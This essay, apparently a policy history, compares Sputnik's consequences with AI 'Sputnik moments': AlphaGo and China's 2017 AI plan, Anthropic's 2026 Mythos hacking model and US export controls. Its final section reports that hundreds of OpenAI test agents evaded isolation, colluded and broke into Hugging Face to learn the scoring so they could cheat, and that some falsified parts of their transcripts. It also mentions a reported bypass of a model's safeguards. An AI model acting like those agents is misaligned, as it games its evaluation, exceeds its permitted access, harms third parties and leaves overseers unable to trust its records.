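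The published paper concludes that the program had "only modest economic effects" on space industries, both locally and nationally. The 2023 draft called the effects "meaningful," with a multiplier of 1.6, about the same as for other government spending, and a 77 percent rate of return. Its conclusion gave some support to calls for a new Sputnik moment. The 77 percent came from the same output estimates as the 1.6 multiplier, so it shouldn't be quoted alongside the published multiplier of 0.3. Both versions find that the spending did not make manufacturers more productive, which is the more important finding for anyone who hopes a crash program will pay for itself.

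### What a study of factories leaves out

An obvious reply is that the Moon program was not meant to help manufacturers in Los Angeles County. The study leaves out NASA's own laboratories and the universities NASA funded, which did more of the basic science. It also leaves out gains in other countries and outside manufacturing, including better weather forecasts. The 2023 draft acknowledges all this and describes its estimates of technological spillovers as a lower bound.

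The method can also miss a benefit that reached all places and industries equally, because it compares some with others. If the space program improved integrated circuits and every manufacturer in the country bought them, the gain would largely cancel out of the comparison. The draft lists integrated circuits, digital communications and computer simulation as fields that the space race advanced.

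This reply has limits, though, because knowledge often spreads first to nearby firms, and the economists looked for such gains and didn't find them. They also cite a 1972 survey of space scientists, which suggested that NASA's contributions to technology were mostly incremental. Kantor thinks the program combined and sped up existing ideas. That would explain both how NASA reached the Moon in eight years and why firms elsewhere had little to learn from it.

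Prestige is even harder to measure. Kantor accepts that the geopolitical benefits were real, and his coauthor, Alexander Whalley, says people should judge the program by how much they value sending someone to the Moon and back. That standard is sensible, but adopting it means giving up the popular argument that the program paid for itself through its inventions.

### Other estimates of the return on public research

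Civilian research as a whole looks much better than NASA's contracts do. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) studies 257 large changes in research funding at five federal agencies since 1947. Fieldhouse and Mertens read budgets, speeches and committee reports to find out why each change happened. They set aside 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages, because these could confuse cause and effect. The creation of NASA after Sputnik is one of their examples of a change made for other reasons.

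They then followed national productivity for 15 years after the remaining changes. When nondefense research funding went up, productivity changed little for several years and then slowly rose. An increase that expanded the government's stock of research by 1 percent eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent. They estimate an average rate of return of 140 to 210 percent, and attribute about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War to government research. They found little evidence that defense research produced lasting gains within 15 years. Secrecy may be one reason, and the gains may also take longer to appear.

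Other estimates are lower but still high. Jones and Summers estimated an average return of 67 percent for all research, private and public, according to Clancy (2025) in *May 2025 Updates*. Clancy notes that this is easy to reconcile with the higher estimate, which covers only civilian government research. Dyèvre (2024), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, used data on firms from 1950 to 2020 and found that a 1 percent fall in the public research spilling over to a firm lowered its productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08 percent.

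These results are in tension with Kantor and Whalley's, because most of the extra nondefense money in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data went to NASA. However, the two studies measure different things. A national study can capture benefits that reached every county, and it includes universities and government laboratories, but it covers only one economy. Space spending surged during a decade of fast growth, and although Fieldhouse and Mertens control for earlier productivity and much else, they acknowledge that their approach can't show the effects of individual programs. It can't separate NASA's contribution to the later gain from that of, say, health research. A high average return on civilian research is therefore weak evidence that Apollo earned a high return.

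### McDougall's objection

In *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), a political history of the space age, the historian Walter McDougall argues that Sputnik led the United States to copy its rival, a harm that would remain even if every program had been productive. The Soviet Union had been the first country to make the state responsible for planning, funding and directing technological change toward its own ends, an approach McDougall calls technocracy. Americans took Sputnik as evidence that technocracy worked and concluded that they needed more of it.

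In McDougall's account, Eisenhower saw the danger and resisted it. Kantor and Whalley quote McDougall's judgment that Eisenhower "did not commit the nation to an all-out race." In his farewell address in January 1961, Eisenhower warned about the military-industrial complex and about the risk that a scientific and technological elite could capture public policy. Kennedy and Johnson had fewer doubts. Once Apollo seemed to show that the government could solve a hard problem by organizing enough experts and money, they and their advisers applied the same confidence to poverty and the war in Vietnam. McDougall saw the lasting damage as this confidence and the power it gave the state over a free society.

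The research budgets give McDougall some support. In 1964 the federal government paid for 66.8 percent of all American research and development, the highest share on record, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2017). Ten companies received nearly 70 percent of NASA's contract spending in 1965. Kantor describes the space race as closer to an industrial policy that favors particular firms than to support for basic science. McDougall disliked much the same kind of state direction.

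But the timing doesn't fit his argument. The federal government already paid for 54 percent of the country's research in 1953, so the Second World War and the early Cold War had produced most of the growth in its role before Sputnik. The surge also didn't last, as federal research spending fell from 2.2 percent of GDP in 1964 to 1.1 percent in 1977 and business paid for a growing share. The government also cut NASA's budget before the first Moon landing, which it presumably would not have done if technologists had captured it.

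McDougall could reasonably answer that the institutions and the habit of mind outlasted the spending, since ARPA and NASA still exist and politicians still ask for moonshots. It is much harder to show that Americans would have trusted experts less in Vietnam if the Soviet satellite had failed to reach orbit. His argument works better as a warning about what a government learns from a successful crash program than as a measure of the harm Sputnik did.

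### What would have happened anyway

Eisenhower had tried to keep defense spending under $38 billion a year. Late in 1957, TIME's *Spending Heads Higher* reported that his administration had abandoned this ceiling and attributed the decision to the two Sputniks. Without them, he would probably have held out longer, and the research budget would have stayed closer to its old trend.

Still, if the United States had avoided the Sputnik shock, it might have had a similar one later. If the Army had launched an American satellite in 1956, the Soviets would still have tested their ICBM, the rocket that launched Sputnik, the next summer, and they would still have had the more powerful launcher. They could well have put the first person into orbit. The United States might then have had its shock in 1961, without NASA or the experience of Project Mercury.

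The charge of overreaction is strongest for missiles, although it applies more to their number than to their design. Polaris submarines and Minuteman silos were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on a runway, which made them worth having even though the missile gap was imaginary. But the country would probably have built such weapons without Sputnik, and the shock mainly increased their number. The evidence for economic spillovers is too weak to justify the spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens mention a study that found productivity gains from defense research in several rich countries, but their own results for the United States are inconclusive.

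Reconnaissance satellites were probably the best investment of the whole period, since they showed how few missiles the Soviets had and later made it possible to check arms agreements. They owed little to the shock, because the Air Force was developing one before Sputnik. Weather satellites were cheap and plainly useful. Apollo cost far more than either and was not a good investment on economic grounds, because the evidence that it made the economy more productive is poor. Eisenhower's science advisers had already said that science alone could not justify sending people. Apollo did win prestige, which has no agreed price, so whether it was a good investment on those grounds depends on whether one thinks Cold War prestige was worth several percent of the federal budget.

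The evidence of high returns is strongest for civilian research, especially basic research, but this was a small part of the surge. The National Science Foundation accounted for about 1 percent of federal research spending in 1964. Federal money for research at universities rose from $229 million in 1957 to $760 million in 1963, according to the table *R&D expenditures at universities and colleges, by source of funds*. It had been growing by more than 13 percent a year before Sputnik, and at that rate it would have reached about $490 million by 1963. The shock may therefore have added about $270 million a year by then, which was a bargain if the estimated returns are even roughly right. ARPA's computer network was also a bargain, though an unplanned one.

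The shock mattered most in education, where it got federal aid past the House. The National Defense Education Act's effect on graduation is still unknown, but the act was probably worth the cost because the sums were small and students had to repay most of the loan money. The baby boom would have forced Congress to do something about colleges during the 1960s anyway, so Sputnik mainly made it act a few years earlier.

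## The Go matches of 2016 and 2017 and China's AI plan

The first AI event widely called a Sputnik moment was a pair of matches at Go, an ancient Chinese board game, which supposedly shocked China. Go has more possible positions than the known universe has atoms, so a computer cannot win by checking them all. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

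### The claim

The best-known version of the claim is in *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing. Lee writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the 2016 match and that the country caught AI fever overnight. He points out that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, but concedes that the excitement did not quite rival the American reaction to Sputnik.

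Others had made the comparison before him. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* reports that two unnamed professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* in July 2017 that the Go defeats had played a part in the plan. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that the professors called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately. Their account is the best evidence for the claim because they had worked on the plan themselves.

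Later writers disagree about which match mattered. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites Lee Sedol's defeat, while a Star Tribune review of Kai-Fu Lee's book cites 27 May 2017, the day of the last game in Ke Jie's match. Harvard's Belfer Center makes the strongest claim, that President Xi Jinping supposedly responded to the champion's defeat by declaring that China had to lead in AI and setting targets for 2020 and 2025.

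### What was already under way

Most of the dates below come from Ding and from Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report on AI and the Chinese military.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | China publishes Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that covers robotics and intelligent manufacturing |
| 2015 | The head of the search company Baidu starts campaigning for a national "China Brain" project |
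| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Chinese military scholars hold a workshop on what the match means for command in war |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year plan for the AI industry |
| July 2016 | The government names 15 research "megaprojects," none of them for AI |
| 1 September 2016 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering gathers experts to draft an AI strategy to 2030 |
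| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as a 16th megaproject |
| 27 May 2017 | Ke Jie loses his last game |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council publishes its plan |

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have caused the plan. On the day of his last game, The New York Times (2017) reported that China was preparing a new multibillion-dollar AI initiative. The passage, reproduced in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, cites two professors whom the government had consulted about the initiative. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, written from the match, reported that the government had already pledged to invest about $15 billion in the AI industry by 2018.

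Drafting had begun at least ten months before the plan came out. Fudan University's notice *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes the meeting of 1 September and says that the science ministry had commissioned the strategy. The experts planned to start with big data, group intelligence, reasoning across media, systems that combine people and machines, and unmanned systems. The finished plan includes the same five fields under slightly different names.

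Lee Sedol's defeat is a better candidate, since it came less than six months before that meeting. Ding found that Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" had their biggest spike of 2016 right after the match. But when officials announced their 15 megaprojects four months later, they included big data and robotics and left out AI. The United States, by contrast, had created ARPA by four months after Sputnik 1.

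Some of the policy also predated the match. The *"Internet Plus" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action Implementation Plan* of May 2016 carries out a 2015 State Council document, according to its opening. It aimed for an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan by 2018. In 2020 a group of Chinese AI researchers, many of whom had worked on the national plan, dated it "2015–2030," according to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020). They may have meant the period the plan covers rather than the years of drafting, but either way the dates start before the match.

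The engineering academy's public case for a national program hardly depended on Go. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, mentions the match as one of several breakthroughs that had raised expectations, but argues mainly that China needed AI for its cities, factories and hospitals. He was also interested in DeepMind software that had made Google's data centers use power more efficiently, because China's data centers consumed as much electricity as the Three Gorges dam produced. The State Council's account of why China needed a plan does not mention Go, though a cabinet would be unlikely to credit a board game even if the matches had been important.

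AlphaGo probably helped people who already wanted a national AI program to get one sooner, much as Sputnik helped the supporters of federal aid to education. AlphaGo may also have made the program bigger. The dates show that the government's work on AI did not begin as a reaction to the matches.

The story of a Go match prompting a government AI program fits South Korea better than China. Two days after Lee Sedol's match ended, President Park Geun-hye held a meeting that HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* calls hastily arranged, and her government promised to spend 1 trillion won ($840 million) by 2020. She said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. However, Gizmodo reported that a research center in the package had already been planned. The Chinese government made no such public response.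 It blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match, possibly to protect national pride.

### American reports and a Chinese ministry

Chinese planners were also reading American documents. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an article by Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania, compares the Chinese plan with three reports that the Obama White House published in late 2016. Both governments wanted to fund more long-term research, work more closely with companies, train more people, and prepare for job losses and other risks. Many details also match, and Allen and Kania joke that the Chinese drafters might have had the White House reports on their desks.

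The first of those reports appeared a month after the Chinese experts met, so the reports could have influenced the plan's contents but not the decision to write one. They also show that the US government was already comparing itself with China. According to Wired's *It's too Late to Stop China From Becoming an AI Superpower* (2017), the October report showed that China had overtaken the United States in about 2013 in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo.

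Four scholars who translated the plan gave other reasons for it within two weeks of its release. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers calls the plan a product of China's planning tradition and "not a moonshot." The Moon program had one clear goal, while this plan looked to him like a long wish list, with some phrases included to satisfy various agencies. He thought its main purposes were domestic, such as holding down healthcare costs in an aging country and improving city transport.

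Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the plan reflected the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministry had been losing influence, and the plan connected AI with nearly all of the ministry's programs and gave it a new office to promote the work. Ding noticed that the plan did not mention the three other agencies behind the 2016 industry plan. Kania, the fourth translator, put more weight on rivalry with other countries.

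The plan's text supports both readings. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says China must seize the initiative. It also discusses pensions, pollution and courts at length. China was racing to some extent, but it would have had plenty of reasons to develop AI even if it had had no rival.

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) date the top leaders' close attention to AI to 2017. They argue that policy since then has depended on how far behind the leaders think China is. For example, they write that after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the government relaxed its approach to regulation to help Chinese companies catch up.

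### The targets and the money

The plan set goals for three dates. The yuan figures are for the industry's output, and the dollar conversions are Ding's.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan |
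| 2030 | Be the world's main center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Ding uses an estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. From that level, output would have to grow tenfold in three years to meet the first target.

In November 2017 the science ministry appointed a 27-member advisory committee, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The education authorities wrote a plan for how universities would carry out the national AI plan. By 2020 the science ministry had set up 15 national AI platforms and planned about 20 pilot zones. That year's call for proposals under the AI megaproject offered money for work such as neural networks modeled on the brain. A separate project aimed to produce a chip by 2021 with 20 times the performance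 and energy efficiency of one made by the American company Nvidia.

It is hard to say how much money the plan itself added. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out. Public investment funds had put more than $1 billion into Chinese startups by early 2018, but these funds covered other industries too.

Kai-Fu Lee says that private investors responded to the government's call, and notes that Chinese startups received 48 percent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, passing American startups for the first time. But the plan appeared more than halfway through that year, and investment in Chinese AI companies from 2014 to 2016 had already exceeded the total for all earlier years. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) observes that the big technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets.

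### The American answer

American commentators treated the plan as a challenge from the start. Axios published *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) the week the plan was released. That November, Kania urged the United States to adopt a "whole-of-nation strategy," with more research money and better recruitment, but also warned that military competition in AI could become a destabilizing arms race.

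The U.S. government responded much more slowly than it had in 1957. Allen and Kania complained that the Trump administration wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's AI research by 10 percent, to $175 million, and had left more than 70 of the 100 posts in the White House science office empty. The treasury secretary had said that AI's effect on jobs was "not even on our radar screen." Congress created a national security commission on AI in August 2018, and in February 2019 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to prioritize AI research.

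The plan was good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but its drafters admitted that the country lacked major original results and high-end chips and had far too few top researchers. Ding's rough index of each country's share of the world's AI capability gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. Tencent's Go program beat Ke Jie in January 2018 after giving him a two-stone head start, but DeepMind had beaten him first. Tencent's win could be cited as evidence that China was already level, though Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* (2018) included the argument that China was following rather than leading.

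By 2019 the race had reached presidential politics. The Intercept collected examples that summer:

- Pete Buttigieg, a Democratic candidate, warned in a debate that China could soon "run circles around us" in AI.
- Politico asked whether another Sputnik moment was around the corner.
- Facebook and Google argued that if Congress regulated them, Chinese companies would get ahead.
- Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sold surveillance technology, wanted an AI program modeled on the nuclear arms race.

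The Intercept objected that none of these people had explained what winning would mean, or why Americans should want to beat China at surveillance. Kania had told Politico that Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, compared with several billion from the whole US government. This sets a city's announced plans against a government's investment, so the comparison is weaker than it sounds. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on how useful such warnings were: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Some of the people who gave these warnings were surely sincere, but many also wanted contracts or lighter regulation.

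### Objections to the phrase

Kai-Fu Lee also had a financial interest, since he invested in Chinese startups. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities to argue that international investors and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar ways. Talk of a Sputnik moment suits both because it justifies spending a lot of money quickly.

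In 2026, writers in Chinese state media objected to the phrase "Sputnik moment". In a 26 June column for the news agency Xinhua, Shao (2026), *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset*, called it a grudging compliment that made Americans anxious about losing their lead. Shao argued that the Cold War comparison no longer fits because the two countries' supply chains are intertwined and their strengths are complementary. He wanted competition to be more like a track race, in which nobody needs to panic when another runner improves.

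People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik*, published on 13 July 2026, proposed the term "DeepSeek moment" in place of "Sputnik moment", which American policymakers and business commentators had widely used for the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 release. According to the article, Chinese innovation is meant to benefit everyone, not to outcompete rivals, and comes from a civilization that values harmony.

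Shao is right that the phrase encourages people to treat another country's success as a threat, but the *People's Daily* account does not match the government's own documents. In the 2017 plan, the government set out to build a "first-mover advantage," and its 2020 call for proposals described seizing the commanding heights of AI technology. Two of the Chinese government's advisers had also used the phrase about AlphaGo, so it was not simply a Western invention. In China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026), the AI scholar Wang Jian argued for paying less attention to the race. But even he wanted people to ask instead which country's AI could contribute more to the world, and he thought China could come out ahead on that by making its AI open source.

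## Claude Mythos in 2026: a leap in hacking ability at an American company

In April 2026 the US government faced an AI surprise from an American company, whereas AlphaGo had come to China from abroad. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the AI model Claude, announced a new model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. This was a frightening AI event, meaning a public incident or demonstration that makes AI look dangerous. It came from a leap in ability rather than an accident or misuse. No rival country is known to have had a better model. The Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over something else.

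### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon, perhaps including some who would not take care to prevent attacks, and it wanted maintainers of important software to fix the flaws before then.

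Anthropic gave them the model for that purpose through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. By October it had widened access into a three-tier program open to security professionals who qualified.

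Anthropic also wrote that the new abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology." The company had a commercial interest in this argument, much as Convair had in a high count of Soviet missiles. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt. Withholding the model cost Anthropic sales but also advertised how good the model was.

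### How large the jump was

Outside testers soon checked the company's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was "a step up" over earlier models in a field that was already improving fast. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and exploiting a known one as separate skills. For exploitation, it combines about 15 benchmarks into one index and compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, a model this capable at exploitation would have arrived around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

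Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.5 for security work, was as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI found that comparisons with the ordinary GPT-5.5 had misled people into concluding that Mythos was no better, because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos and several benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

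The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws on record across 21 organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

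Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in exploitation was large and the improvement in discovery uncertain. Schneier's charge therefore goes too far, although Anthropic had claimed a leap in both. Outsiders had a reasonable measurement within about two months, whereas nearly four years passed between Sputnik and the estimate that ended the missile gap debate.

### Two quarrels with one company

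The government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are easy to misread because a dispute over military use was under way before anyone outside the company had heard of Mythos. The table separates that dispute from the dealings over Mythos.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and the Pentagon declares the company a supply-chain risk | Military use dispute |
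| 2 June | Trump signs an order on AI and cybersecurity | Hacking ability |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models | Hacking ability, perhaps with some influence from the dispute |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | New safeguards and promises from Anthropic |
| Mid-July | The Air Force tells contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September | Military use dispute |
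| By mid-August | The Air Force tells them to disregard this for now | Probably the wish to keep using Mythos |
| 25 September | An appeals court upholds one of the Pentagon's two risk designations | Military use dispute |

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow two of these uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The order came more than five weeks before the Mythos announcement.

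Anthropic sued. According to MeriTalk, split rulings from two courts meant that by April the company could not work on Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could still use its models while the cases continued.

In late August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of two designations that Hegseth had made under different laws. She called it "unlawful retaliation," according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing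 on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic restricted its models too much, but when the Commerce Department acted in June, it complained that people could get around the restrictions.

### The June order

Some policy analysts wanted fast action because of Mythos. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. The administration spent the spring drafting an executive order with Anthropic's help, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company.

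Trump was due to sign a draft executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says the rejection reportedly followed objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* cites concern that the draft would hurt American competitiveness in AI. Trump signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June, so fear of losing a race weakened a safety measure before it took effect.

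The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to strengthen their defenses and had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry could find and repair software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would decide which models were good enough at hacking to need special handling. Developers could then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before giving access to other trusted partners. The order ruled out any mandatory license for new models.

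Mythos was very likely the main reason for the order. The order does not name the model, so the evidence is indirect. In a background note, the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites an article about Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's ten weeks of close work with officials up to the end of June, which would have begun about two weeks after Mythos was announced.

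### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could use either version. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

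The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

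Both grounds were tenuous. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. The second ground concerned particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick justified the controls by saying that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might exploit the models, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also do the tasks in the report. If that is right, China already had the capabilities the report described, and the controls did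 not withhold them. Officials may have feared that other bypasses would expose much more, which Anthropic's test could not rule out.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and he acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter. He also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the June order, which makes the order's review less voluntary than its text suggests.

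The department began easing the controls on 26 June, when it let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) adds that Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use, and that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

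Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that some people suspected this was partly revenge for the earlier dispute. The treatment of OpenAI suggests a broader worry about hacking, because on 26 June that company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The dispute may partly explain why Anthropic got an order rather than a request, but so may the timing, since Fable 5 was already on sale.

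### The agencies that wanted to keep it

While part of the government was trying to remove Anthropic's products, the NSA was relying on Mythos. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior NSA officials argued that it would be far harder to repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems without the model. The NSA was still allowed to use it, even though the agency belongs to the Defense Department.

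It was also interested in using Mythos for attack. Current and former officials described tests of whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks, and one recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament." CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons." They were reasoning as if in an arms race, although the United States already had the model. The Air Force's reversal in August fits these arguments, but officials called it temporary, and the Pentagon kept its label on the company.

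### No new agency and no new money

Sputnik led to ARPA and NASA within a year, but there is no record of a new American agency or appropriation in response to Mythos. The Treasury's clearinghouse was a new function inside an existing department. The June order asked the budget office whether existing grant programs had spare money, expanded an existing hiring program, and made all its measures subject to available funds.

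Kessler's bureau asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Members questioned him about Anthropic at the same hearing, but S&P Global does not report any link between the request and Mythos. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already spent billions of dollars on AI, mostly without anticipating anything like Mythos. The clearest new financial support came from Anthropic, which gave its partners free use of the model.

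### China and other foreign governments

Many foreign governments responded by asking for access. On 1 June, the European Commission confirmed an agreement to use Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Eleven days later, the export controls barred foreigners from the newest version.

China had no access to Mythos. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that Chinese officials privately feared the United States would turn the model into an offensive weapon, even as their government promoted cheap, open AI to the world. American experts estimated that China's best models were about six months behind or less, so China could expect to have a similar model fairly soon.

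*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reported that some Chinese officials also talked privately about arms control. Trump said AI would come up when he met Xi Jinping in September. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, thought China was more willing to discuss AI than nuclear weapons or missile defense because it believed the United States had an advantage. The United States had likewise felt behind when Eisenhower offered to ban ICBMs in 1958.

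Neither account names a Chinese program, budget or policy adopted in response to Mythos, and none appears to be documented elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that China did nothing, because a government that feared an American cyber weapon would have good reason to hide its countermeasures. China also had a national AI plan and companies close behind the American ones, so it could have sped up its work without announcing anything new.

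## The OpenAI agents' break-in of July 2026 and the political response

In July 2026, three months after the Mythos announcement, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, but the attack was not part of the test. OpenAI later called the break-in a warning shot, a term for a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt preventive action.

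Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had managed to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

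The investigators took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI. They depended on the company for their data, and it could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted. They also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated had small parts that agents had falsified. If agents get better at falsifying transcripts, later investigations will be harder.

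### What followed, and what the break-in caused

A good deal happened in AI politics between July and December 2026, and much of it had other causes.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Connection with the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | The White House is monitoring the incident | Direct |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Probable, from the timing |
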